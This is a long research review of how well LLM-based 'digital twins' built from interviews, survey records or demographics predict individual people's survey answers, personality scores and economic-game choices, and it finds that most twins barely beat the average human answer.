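Survey twins have clearly lower average error than interview twins, even though the correlations within each person are almost equal. Interview twins identify which of a person's traits are high and which are low as well as survey twins do, but they exaggerate the differences between traits and are less accurate about the person's overall level. Survey twins are given the person's ratings of statements about the other four traits, which presumably indicate how that person uses the scale.

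Accuracy also depends on what the interviewer asks about. The script has questions about stress, depression and anxiety, and Opus 5.5 found a stated or implied answer in the transcript for 84% of the neuroticism items but only 29% of the openness items. The interview's improvement over demographics is also largest for neuroticism, where the average error falls from 0.76 to 0.62. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Wang and colleagues replaced the life story with an interview designed around personality. The new interview took less than half as long and was at least as accurate.

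### Five games for money

Surveys and personality inventories both ask people to describe themselves. The economic games asked participants to make choices that could affect their pay.

In the dictator game, a player gets $5 and decides how much to give another participant, who has no say. In the trust game, the first player gets $3 and chooses how much to send to the second. The experimenters triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four people get $4 each and choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and share it equally, so a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get $6 if both cooperate and $4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $8 and the other player $2.

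With choices rescaled from 0 to 1, twins with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the sample mean for everyone. Demographic twins had an error of 0.27, and people's own retest had an error of 0.21. Park and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that interview twins would beat random guessing, demographic twins and twins with a self-description. The hypothesis held for the GSS and for the average over the personality traits, but in the games interview twins beat only random guessing.

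The 2024 paper's figure for the games was a normalised correlation of 0.66, which gave a much better impression. That was again a correlation within each person, which mostly rewards knowing which games draw larger amounts from people in general. With Opus 5.5, the raw version of this score is 0.56 for demographic twins and only 0.45 for those with the interview and survey. The between-person correlations are far lower:

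| Choice | Interview | Interview and survey | Own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, amount given | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Trust game, amount sent | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Trust game, share returned | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Public goods, contribution | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

People's own inconsistency explains little of the twins' failure in these games. The 200 participants whose twins the researchers ran twice made the same choice at the retest only 53% of the time. But correcting for noise in both people's and twins' choices raises the interview twins' average correlation only from 0.11 to 0.19, which would still account for less than 4% of the stable differences between people.

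### Are the twins too rational?

Park and colleagues call the problem hyper-rationality, Peng and colleagues' term for twins that choose more rationally than people do. They measure how much further the average twin goes than the average person toward the choice that would earn the most money. The difference is 0.043 for twins with the interview and survey, 0.042 for demographic twins, and 0.013 for people's second round compared with their first.

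The explanation fits the public goods game, where a player earns the most by keeping everything. People contributed 74% of their money, and the fully informed twins contributed 56%. This game accounts for more than four-fifths of the 0.043 average across all five games.

Profit-seeking doesn't explain how the twins differed from people in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, second players returned 47% of the tripled amount, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41 and sending everything was the most profitable choice. The twins sent 52%, while people sent 68%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, the twins cooperated slightly more often than people, at 70% against 64%.

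The twins' choices can be described more simply as staying mostly near the model's default. Without any information about a person, Opus 5.5 sends half its money in the trust game, contributes half in the public goods game and always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Adding the interview and survey hardly changed the first two choices but moved the rate of cooperation far from the default.

Neither description explains why the twins' predictions fail to capture differences between people. If every twin were too selfish by the same amount, the between-person correlation would not change. Correcting the twins' average would not solve the problem either, because predicting the right average for everyone still leaves an error of 0.28.

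A better explanation is that the interviews lacked the relevant information. No one said in their interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Knowing a person's views on welfare or how close they are to their family may not help much in predicting what they would do with $5 in a game with an anonymous stranger.

### Other attempts to predict individual choices

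*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) found the same lack of information in a smaller study with a different interview. An AI model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, asking ten questions on areas of psychology and a few follow-ups. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, including versions of the trolley problem and the dictator game. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of their answers correctly from the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7% of the time.

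With 46 people, the study cannot rule out a gain of about three points over the model with no information, but it can rule out one as large as the ten points that interviews add on the GSS. Su and colleagues had another model look for the cause of each error on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that would favour the person's choice. The interviews did help with personality, raising the share of people whose Myers-Briggs type (one of 16) was among GPT-5's two guesses from 33% to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions. They did not retest participants, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 60% was predictable.

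Another possible cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), using behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, nearly always predicted people's responses better than the assistants made from them, and the difference grew in newer generations of one model family. This supports the idea that assistants are biased towards the correct or sensible choice.

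But the base models were no better than the assistants at using information about individuals. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, education, diagnosis and questionnaire scores to the prompt, the benefit was close to zero for both, with effect sizes from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. These facts contained much less information than a two-hour interview, and the models could probably learn more from the person's earlier responses in the same experiment, which were already in the transcript. Even so, undoing the assistant training seems unlikely to be enough to make twins capture the differences between individuals.

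People's choices in other games should be better evidence of how they will play than anything they say in an interview. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) used such choices to predict how 1,734 people would play. The researchers described a player to GPT-4.1 by rating up to five traits from 1 to 5: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. For each person, they found the ratings that made the model's play most similar to that person's in at least four games. They then had the model play a different game with the same ratings and compared its choice with the person's.

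The average error was 1.11 times that of a conventional machine-learning model, which had the advantage of training on other people's choices in the game it predicted. Using another human player's choice, picked at random, as the prediction gave an error 1.43 times the trained model's. Jackson and colleagues therefore conclude that their types carry over to new games.

A random player's choice is a weak baseline, however, because that player's deviation from the average adds to the error. Predicting the median choice for everyone avoids this. If the choices in a game follow a bell curve, the median's error is smaller than the random player's by a factor of √2, and if they are spread evenly over the scale, by a factor of 4/3. Dividing 1.43 by these factors gives 1.01 and 1.07, both slightly better than the types' 1.11. The median would lose this advantage in games where people cluster at the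 two extremes, so a firm comparison would require the actual choices. On this estimate, though, even a trained model that knows how someone played several other games would be only slightly more accurate than predicting the median for everyone.

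## How well do twins built from 500 survey answers predict answers to new questions?

Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot rebuild the twins built from them or test them on other questions. Anyone can download Twin-2K-500, which contains the survey answers of 2,058 Americans. Its creators first tested twins on famous experiments, and a larger team then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people. In those studies, twins given the full survey record distinguished between people slightly better than twins given only demographic facts, but their predictions were no closer to people's actual answers.

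### What the panel answered

*Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the version of the Twin-2K-500 paper published in the journal *Marketing Science*, lists where the 500 questions come from. Of these, 279 come from 19 personality tests, on traits from extraversion to tight-fistedness. Another 85 test reasoning and knowledge, 34 measure economic preferences such as patience and trust, and 14 ask for demographic facts. The remaining 88 are the held-out items, made up of 48 questions from 16 experiments on judgement and 40 decisions about buying a product.

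Participants spent almost two and a half hours on the four waves and earned $37. Of the 2,509 who completed the first wave, 82% also completed the other three. In the fourth wave, each participant saw the same version of each experiment they had seen earlier, so a change in wording cannot explain a changed answer.

Twins built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reached a range accuracy of 71.7% on the held-out tasks. People who retook the tasks matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, which gives the twins a normalised accuracy of about 88%. But random guessing scores 59.2%, or 72% when normalised. The twins' score is therefore a little over halfway between random guessing and the retest. Other prompts, formats and models scored between 68% and 72%.

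These averages weight each of the 17 tasks equally, so a single question about a vaccine counts as much as all 40 purchase decisions together.

### Which known effects the twins reproduced

In 11 of the experiments, different people saw different versions of a question, and the researchers compared the groups' average answers. The human participants showed the expected effect in ten of these experiments both times they answered. The twins fully reproduced the effect in five of those ten.

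| Experiment | What people did | What the twins did |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Took more risks when the same outcomes were described as losses | Same |
| Linda problem | Rated "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" | Same |
| Relative savings | Were readier to drive to another shop when the discount was a larger share of the price | Same |
| Myside bias | Supported banning a German car in the US more than an American car in Germany | Same |
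| Buying and selling prices | Asked for more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it | Same |
| Anchoring | Gave higher estimates after seeing a high number | Same for the height of a tree, no effect for the number of African countries |
| Outcome bias | Judged a doctor's decision more kindly if the operation succeeded | No difference |
| Sunk cost | Bought more when they had already paid for something | Reversed |
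| Allais problem | Changed their attitude to risk in a way that standard utility theory rules out | No change |
| Less is more | Preferred options with a possible loss to one without, on three questions | Same on one question |

In the other five experiments, everyone got the same questions, and the twins matched people in two of them. Like people, the twins overestimated public support for the policies they favoured, and a significant share chose to draw from a large tray of marbles even though a small tray offered better odds.

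Many of the failures occurred because nearly all the twins gave the same answer. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of twins gave the correct number, 54, compared with about 10% of people. Every twin chose the safer option in the Allais problem, while people were much more divided. Every twin also used the best strategy in a guessing task, compared with only about 30% of people. About 45% of people said they would refuse a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but protects against a flu with a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of twins.

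An experiment's average effect gives little information about individuals, so even the five successes are weak evidence that the twins captured what was particular to the people they represented. There is stronger evidence that they failed to do so on the questions where every twin gave the same answer, because those answers did not depend on which person the twin represented.

### Nineteen new studies

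Famous experiments are also a poor test because a language model has probably read about them. The mega-study by Peng and colleagues (*Science Advances*, September 2026) therefore mixed established experiments with new and unpublished ones. Its 23 authors each brought questions from their own fields, including hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods, creativity and political donations. The studies ran between April and June 2025 and averaged about 700 participants each.

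The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's complete Twin-2K-500 record, about 128,000 characters of text, and then asked it the same versions of the questions that person had answered. They compared the twin's answers with the person's on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Before collecting the data, they registered all the outcomes and the use of correlation as the score. They added the accuracy scores and the weaker personas later, as exploratory analysis.

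| Information in the prompt | Range accuracy | Between-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random guessing by about 12 points. A model given no information about the person achieves almost 90% of that gain, and one given 14 demographic facts achieves 98%. Going from demographics to hundreds of answers adds 0.2 points, which is well within chance (p = 0.37). Neither the mega-study nor the original tests of Twin-2K-500 compared the twins with the average human answer, but later reanalyses did.

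The correlations were positive on 157 of the 164 outcomes, and 97 remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The average correlation was small, at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Noise in people's answers cannot explain such a low figure. The mega-study has no retest, but if its questions were as reliable as typical opinion questions (a reliability of 0.67), the highest possible correlation would be 0.82, and the twins would explain about 6% of the stable differences between people. Even if the questions were as unreliable as the worst laboratory tasks (0.2), the twins would explain only 19%.

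The result is closer to the average correlation of 0.11 that Park and colleagues' interview twins had in economic games than to the 0.57 they had on attitude questions. This fits the information available, since a twin predicting one answer in a social survey can use the person's answers to closely related questions, while a personality record seldom contains anything as closely related to a view on hiring algorithms. The two attitude figures are not strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues' method of correlating answers gives higher numbers.

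The twins' group averages were also off, differing from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. That is about the error expected from surveying five people. Peng and colleagues compare it to surveying ten, but the average of ten people's answers would typically be off by only 0.25 standard deviations.

### Better at sorting people, no better at predicting them

The rating of how much people felt a lack of control, described earlier, shows this contrast most clearly. The full record raised its correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but on a seven-point scale the gain in accuracy would reduce the average error only from 0.65 points to 0.56. Peng and colleagues picked this outcome because the contrast is so sharp, and few others can have improved as much. The record includes questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which presumably help with this question more than with most.

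As in the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, predictions can put people in the right order and still be inaccurate because their average is wrong. Weak correlation causes trouble even when the average is right, because any difference between the twins' answers carries a cost as well as a benefit. The trade-off is easiest to see with squared errors. If h is the standard deviation of people's answers, t that of the twins' answers and r the correlation between them, then

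average squared error = (difference in means)² + h² + t² − 2rth.

Variation among the twins adds t² to the error and removes 2rth. It reduces the error overall only if t is smaller than 2rh.

Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers is 0.2, and the twins' average is correct. Predicting that average for everyone gives a typical error of 25 points (the square root of the average squared error). If the twins' answers have a standard deviation of 5, the typical error falls to 24.5. With a standard deviation of 10 it is 25 again, and with 20 it rises to 28.7. At best, a correlation of 0.2 removes 4% of the squared error, so a persona can contain real information about a person and still barely change the accuracy score.

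### Comparison with a conventional model

The survey record may not contain the information needed to predict these answers, or GPT-4.1 may fail to use it. To find out which, Peng and colleagues gave the same records to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Unlike a twin, XGBoost needs some people's real answers to each new question before it can predict everyone else's.

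An older, cheaper method was trained separately on each of the 106 outcomes with more than 650 respondents. Using the full records, it needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' between-person correlation. Using only demographics, it needed about 225 to match twins built from demographics alone. The twins are therefore useful to a researcher who has no answers to a new question, but one who can survey 200 people can rank respondents equally well with the older method.

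XGBoost caught up with the twins much sooner on accuracy, after about 75 answers, probably because a few dozen answers are enough to roughly estimate the average, which a twin has to guess.

Even with 650 people's answers to learn from, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Peng and colleagues conclude that the records, though they draw on decades of psychological research, have limited potential for predicting these outcomes. The result suggests that a better language model would not be enough on its own. But 650 people are few for learning how hundreds of survey answers relate to a new question, so the records could support a higher correlation with more people's data or a different method.

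### Too close to the base model

Peng and colleagues described five distortions in the twins' answers. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that the persona moves a twin too little from the answer the model would give without it. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. On average, the answer of a twin with the full persona was 17.5% of the scale away from the answer of a model with an empty persona, and 25.2% away from the real person's answer.

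That comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because people's own answers vary. On the original held-out tasks, people's two answers to the same question differed by 0.183 of the scale, so even a twin that exactly repeated a person's previous answer would have some error in predicting the next one.

A narrower spread is also not always a fault, because a good prediction leaves out the noise and so should vary less than the answers themselves. Peng and colleagues suggest measuring progress by whether the twins' standard deviation approaches that of people, which makes sense if the twins are to replace a sample of respondents. But more spread improves predictions only if the correlation rises with it. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, twins that varied as much as people would have a typical error of 31.6 points, against 25 for giving everyone the average. Random variation could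 also widen the spread, as it did for the simulated publics that Bang and colleagues examined.

### Stereotypes

Full twins' answers differed less from those of demographic twins (by 0.132 of the scale) than from those of empty-persona twins (0.175) or real people (0.252). Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the twins rely on demographic stereotypes despite everything else in the record.

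The two kinds of twin should give somewhat similar answers, since both use the same model and the same 14 facts, but the full record also barely reduces the error. A demographic twin's answer is on average 0.254 of the scale away from the person's. The full record moves the twin's answer by 0.132 but leaves it 0.252 away. Some of that movement is random, because the model's answers vary between runs, but most of the rest must take twins' answers away from the person's about as often as towards them.

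In a more direct example, one of the 19 studies asked about fees and surcharges, and whether the government should regulate them. Among both people and twins, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did, but the liberals' twins supported it more strongly than the liberals themselves. Similarly, Park and colleagues' interview twins agreed more often with demographic twins than with the person interviewed.

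### Whose answers the twins predict best

Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. They found it by training another XGBoost model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then varying one characteristic at a time.

The bias might come from training text that overrepresents educated, well-off people. It might also come from people answering inconsistently, because Park and colleagues found that participants with little education or very low incomes changed their answers most at the retest. The 19 new studies had no retest, so nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

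The political result conflicts with that of Park and colleagues, whose twins were among the least accurate for moderates. Differences in scoring may explain much of the conflict. On a seven-point scale, a prediction can miss an answer of 4 by at most three steps, but it can miss an answer of 7 by six. Range accuracy therefore favours people who choose middling answers, especially when the twins' answers have a narrow spread. The exact-match score that Park and colleagues used for attitudes gives them no such advantage.

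### Opinions that the twins share

Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the twins' answers were more likely to describe others as fair and trustworthy, and showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They also favoured more regulation of fees, were more accepting of hiring algorithms, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. Peng and colleagues call these views both "pro-human" and "pro-technology", and group them as ideological biases.

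The researchers chose the examples for these labels afterwards from 31 preregistered comparisons, and some fit poorly. People valued a luxury product more when it came with a digital certificate, but the twins did not, which does not suggest a bias towards technology. The twins also rated creative ideas lower when told that a human had produced them, although they were otherwise "pro-human".

The original data show a plainer political difference. Toubia and colleagues report that about 45% of participants supported more deportations of people in the country illegally, but only 26% of their twins did. A shift like this makes predictions less accurate and would mislead anyone using twins in place of an opinion poll. But if it affected every twin equally, it would not change how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another.

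### Too rational, or too familiar with the research?

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew far more than people about fees and surcharges, had better intuition about numbers, and more often planned their online viewing to influence future recommendations. Unlike people, they didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes the original more popular. Peng and colleagues also cite the twins' lack of a compromise effect, a preference for the middle option, but the people in their study didn't show that effect either.

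Some of the twins' errors seem to come more from knowledge of published research than from rationality. The clearest case is a pair of experiments on defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. Peng and colleagues found that people tended to stay with a green energy plan when it was the default, but defaults did not affect their choices about organ donation. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, the subject of a famous study, but none for green energy, where the design was unpublished.

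A study of misinformation gave a similar result. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy makes them less willing to share false headlines. In this study, the prompt had no reliable effect on the participants, but it worked on their twins, as the earlier research would predict. These twins are therefore a poor way to check whether a published effect is real, because they may just repeat the published finding.

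Familiarity with the research may also help explain why twins reproduced some effects in the original tests, such as framing and the Linda problem, which appear in many textbooks. It can't be the whole explanation, because textbooks also cover sunk costs and the Allais problem, where the twins failed.

Experts did not foresee where twins would be wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for people and for twins. The 95% confidence interval of their predictions contained the actual effect in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

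### Which kinds of question work better

Peng and colleagues compared types of question, as they had planned in advance. After allowing for differences between the 19 studies, they found higher correlations for outcomes about thinking skills, people's dealings with technology, personality, conflict and helping others, and for questions with a response scale. Correlations were lower for political outcomes, for judgements of whether something is good or bad, and for questions where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer. Twins seemed to give such answers more often than people did.

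Correlations were also lower when participants saw different versions of a question. A twin then has to predict how the change in wording affects its person, and the twins sometimes overreacted. For instance, writing about a time when they felt grateful or out of control changed the twins' reported feelings more than it changed people's. A person's text did resemble their own twin's text more than a randomly chosen twin's, so the twins' texts contained something individual.

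These comparisons are a rough guide to where twins might be useful. Each type of question appeared in only a few of the 19 studies, so the result for each type depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked. People may also answer some types more consistently than others. A low correlation on political outcomes could mean that the twins predicted settled opinions incorrectly, or that participants had no settled opinion on matters such as donors who give to both parties.

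## How much do these predictions add to the average answer?

Ahn and colleagues tested the twins built by Toubia and colleagues, those built by Peng and colleagues, and the predictions of two other projects. In all four cases, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using each person's own twin. This seems to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, whose best-informed twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points on survey questions.

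### Splitting one answer into parts

The method of Ahn and colleagues splits an answer three times. Suppose Dev rates three plans for his city from 0 to 100. He gives new bicycle lanes 76, and the average rating is 60, so his deviation is 16 points. If he could rate the lanes many times without remembering his earlier ratings, his deviation would average 20 points. Those 20 points are the stable part of his deviation, and the remaining −4 is noise. His stable part averages 6 points over the three plans, which is his general tendency to rate plans higher than other people do. The other 14 of the 20 points are his reaction to bicycle lanes in particular.

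| Plan | Average answer | Dev's answer | Deviation | Noise | Stable part | General tendency | Item-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle lanes | 60 | 76 | +16 | −4 | +20 | +6 | +14 |
| Later closing for bars | 40 | 42 | +2 | +7 | −5 | +6 | −11 |
| Free museums | 70 | 75 | +5 | +2 | +3 | +6 | −3 |

A personality test that found Dev agreeable might help a twin predict the 6 points, because those points apply to everything he rates. To predict the +14 and the −11, the twin would need information related to those plans, for example that he cycles to work and lives above a bar.

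Real participants answer twice at most, so nobody can calculate these parts for one person, but researchers can estimate how much each part varies across many people. A person's answers to the same item on two occasions share both the general tendency and the item-specific part. Their answers to different items on the two occasions share only the general tendency. The variance of the item-specific part is therefore the covariance between same-item answers minus the covariance between different-item answers.

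Ahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on this reasoning to 49 Twin-2K-500 items with ordered answer scales, which they rescaled to 0–100. A person's deviation on one of these items has a standard deviation of 26 points.

| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 6.6 points |
| Item-specific part | 54.8% | 19.3 points |
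| Noise | 38.8% | 16.2 points |

Most of what is stable in people's answers therefore depends on the particular question. A twin given each person's exact general tendency and nothing else would explain only 6.4% of the variance in deviations. General tendencies matter more when the questions are similar. They account for 18.9% among ten questions about policy support.

### The average answer against the twins

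The de-meaned R² is the squared correlation between real and predicted deviations from each item's average human answer. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of the predicted deviations, so they would score 100% even if each were exactly a tenth of the real one. The score should therefore be reported with an accuracy figure.

The four datasets differ in the people, the questions and the model. The first contains the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, and the second contains most of the 19 new studies with the same pool of people. The third contains GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues made for the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. The fourth is SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Its creators fine-tuned a small open model on 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues scored the model on the other 40.

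| Dataset | Model | Twins' accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The definition of accuracy varies slightly between rows, so only figures in the same row can be safely compared. The average answer beats the predictions by 1.1 to 2.9 points. For most of these items, the median would be an even better single guess, because it gives a smaller absolute error than the mean.

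Only Twin-2K-500 has a retest, in which people matched their own earlier answers with 81.6% accuracy. Dividing by that figure gives a normalised accuracy of 89% for the twins and 93% for the average answer. The gap between the average answer and the retest is 6.1 points. The twins score 2.9 points below the average answer, so the share of the gap they close is −48%.

For each of 1,567 participants in the new studies, Ahn and colleagues also correlated the person's answers across questions with the twin's predictions and with the other participants' average answers. The average correlation was 0.35 with the twin's predictions and 0.42 with the others' average answers.

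The twins do contain some information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues took predictions from the new studies and shuffled them among people in the same study 10,000 times. The de-meaned R² was 4.4% with the correct pairing and never rose above 0.04% with a shuffled one.

Twins' predictions can be less accurate than the average answer, even though they use real information about each person, partly because the twins also have to estimate that average. The baseline is calculated from other participants' answers, which the twins aren't given. In the new studies, the twins' averages were off by 8.6 points on a typical item. But correcting these averages raises the twins' de-meaned R² only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

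The other reason is that the twins differ from one another by more than their information justifies. By the formula in the previous section, differences between twins reduce the squared error only if their correlation with people's answers is more than half the ratio of the twins' spread to people's spread. In the new studies that ratio is 0.63, so the twins would need a correlation of about 0.32, but theirs is 0.24 after the correction. Even if their averages were perfect, their squared error would be about 10% higher than the baseline's. Shrinking their differences to about a quarter of people's spread would make it about 6% lower than the baseline's, but a researcher would need some human answers to know how far to shrink them.

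### How much of the stable part do the twins recover?

The twins' de-meaned R² on Twin-2K-500 is about 9% of the 61.2% that a perfect predictor could reach. Ahn and colleagues also calculated how much of each stable part the twins recover, and compared this with how much the person's own earlier answers to the same questions recover.

| Predictor | General tendency recovered | Item-specific part recovered |
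|---|---|---|
| Twin | 32% | 10% |
| Person's earlier answers | 88% | 58% |

The 19 new studies have no retest. If their questions are as reliable as those of Twin-2K-500, with a retest correlation of 0.61, the twins also recover 9% of the item-specific part in these studies. If the correlation were only 0.30, the twins would still recover only about a quarter.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between kinds of question. In one Twin-2K-500 task, people said how strongly they supported ten policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. Most of the other 29 items come from experiments in which different people saw different versions of a question. The table shows percentages of the variance in deviations within each set.

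| Items | Stable and item-specific | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7% | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9% | 15.8% | 1.5% |
| Other 29 items | 49.7% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

For people's own policy views, a twin recovers about a third as much as the person's earlier answers do. For the other 29 items, it recovers almost nothing, although people's reactions to those items are nearly as stable as their policy views. The persona includes political views, which help a lot in predicting whether someone supports a policy, but probably help little in predicting how that person judges a doctor whose patient died.

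The middle row suggests that sharing a topic isn't enough. Knowing that someone is conservative helps predict which policies they support, but not how popular they think those policies are. The two sets also used different scales, five points for people's own views and a 0-to-100 slider for the estimates, so the format may explain part of the contrast.

The results were also uneven in the election survey. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but 5% in their interest in politics and 0.05% in their patriotism. The 10.8% for the whole set depends almost entirely on ideology and party identification, which are closely related.

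A twin could miss the item-specific part because the persona lacks the information or because the model doesn't use it. To see how much information was available, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a statistical model that keeps its weights small to avoid memorising the data. Unlike a twin, it learned from other participants' answers to each item. It reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4% on Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% on the new studies, compared with the twins' 5.3% and 4.4%. The records therefore contain at least two or three times as much usable information as the twins used. But the regression explained only a quarter of the stable variance on Twin-2K-500, so the records probably lack much of the information too.

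### Other panels and other baselines

Tests with other people and other baselines mostly give similar results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four models, two Claude and two Llama, demographic facts about real respondents and had them answer ten questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Its baselines were stricter than the average answer. One was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and others were conventional models trained on the same facts.

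On the American questions, the language models at best tied with the lookup table and did worse than the trained models. On the international questions, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the strongest baseline. Giving partial credit for near misses did not close the gap. Each question had only about 100 respondents, so small differences would be uncertain, but these are large.

Chen and colleagues also found a likely cause, which is that the models greatly exaggerate a real relationship. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence Americans have in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The rule about spread and correlation implies that this kind of exaggeration makes predictions less accurate than leaving the relationship out.

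A persona built only from demographics is a weak test of a digital twin. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used much longer records from the LISS panel, which has surveyed the same Dutch households for years. The researchers built personas from 34 background facts plus answers from before 2023, and predicted answers from 2023 onwards. In one of their two tasks, they used a person's answers to one-off surveys to predict that person's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, religion and politics.

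For 500 people on that task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without any information about the person, and the best combination of persona and model matched 53.6%. Jia and colleagues did not include the most common answer as a baseline, but it should match at least about 47.8%, because no prediction that ignores the person can be expected to match more answers than the most common one does. The personas therefore beat that baseline by at most about six points, and may not beat it at all.

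Their other results fit a model that relies on typical answers. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike, and for people who give common answers. When Jia and colleagues sorted people into groups by their patterns of answers, the groups from the simulated answers barely matched those from the real answers. On a measure where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement, 11 of the 12 combinations of persona and model scored 0.01 or less, and the other scored 0.13.

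Kinzinger and Hartmann tested twins on socio-economic survey data in *Synthetic Personalities*. Ahn and colleagues note that a model with no persona got many of those answers right because the questions each had a dominant answer it could guess. They also cite two studies with low between-person correlations. Steven Wang and colleagues found a median of 0.028, and Ana Stojanov found averages from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona. So the average of 0.197 in the 19 new studies is fairly typical.

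Text that people write for other purposes has not helped reliably either. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), four models read a person's Facebook posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, the predictions often stayed near the middle.

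When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 turned the scores into consistent questionnaire answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So the main difficulty, at least for GPT-4, seems to be inferring those traits from the posts. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may infer more from the same text.

### Why did the interview-based twins beat the most common answer?

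On the GSS, the twins that Park and colleagues gave the most information closed two-thirds of the gap between how well the most common answer predicts people's answers and how well their own retest does. Ahn and colleagues cite the 2024 version of that study, which did not report the most-common-answer baseline, and they did not rescore its data. The two results could differ because of the score, the model, the questions or the information in the personas.

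Park and colleagues count exact matches on the GSS, whereas Ahn and colleagues mostly give partial credit for near misses. Partial credit helps the average answer, because a guess near the middle of a scale is seldom far off, and this leaves less room for a twin to do better. The retest beats the baseline by 20.2 points on the GSS but by only 6.1 on Twin-2K-500. The results still differ widely when measured as the share of this gap closed, which allows for the difference in room. The share is 67% on the GSS and −48% on Twin-2K-500.

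The table uses the rule about spread and correlation to compare the two studies without relying on either accuracy score. For Park and colleagues, it uses the interview twins.

| Items | Twins' spread ÷ people's | Correlation needed | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS questions with ordered answers | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Personality | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Economic games | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
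| New studies | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Election survey | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| SocSci210 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

These figures are rough. The spreads are medians over items, and the correlations in the last four rows are the square roots of the de-meaned R². The GSS correlation is latent, which tends to make it higher than an ordinary correlation, but it would have to fall by more than a quarter to drop below the level needed. The twins reach the level needed on GSS questions and personality but fall short on everything else, including the games, which used the same interview twins.

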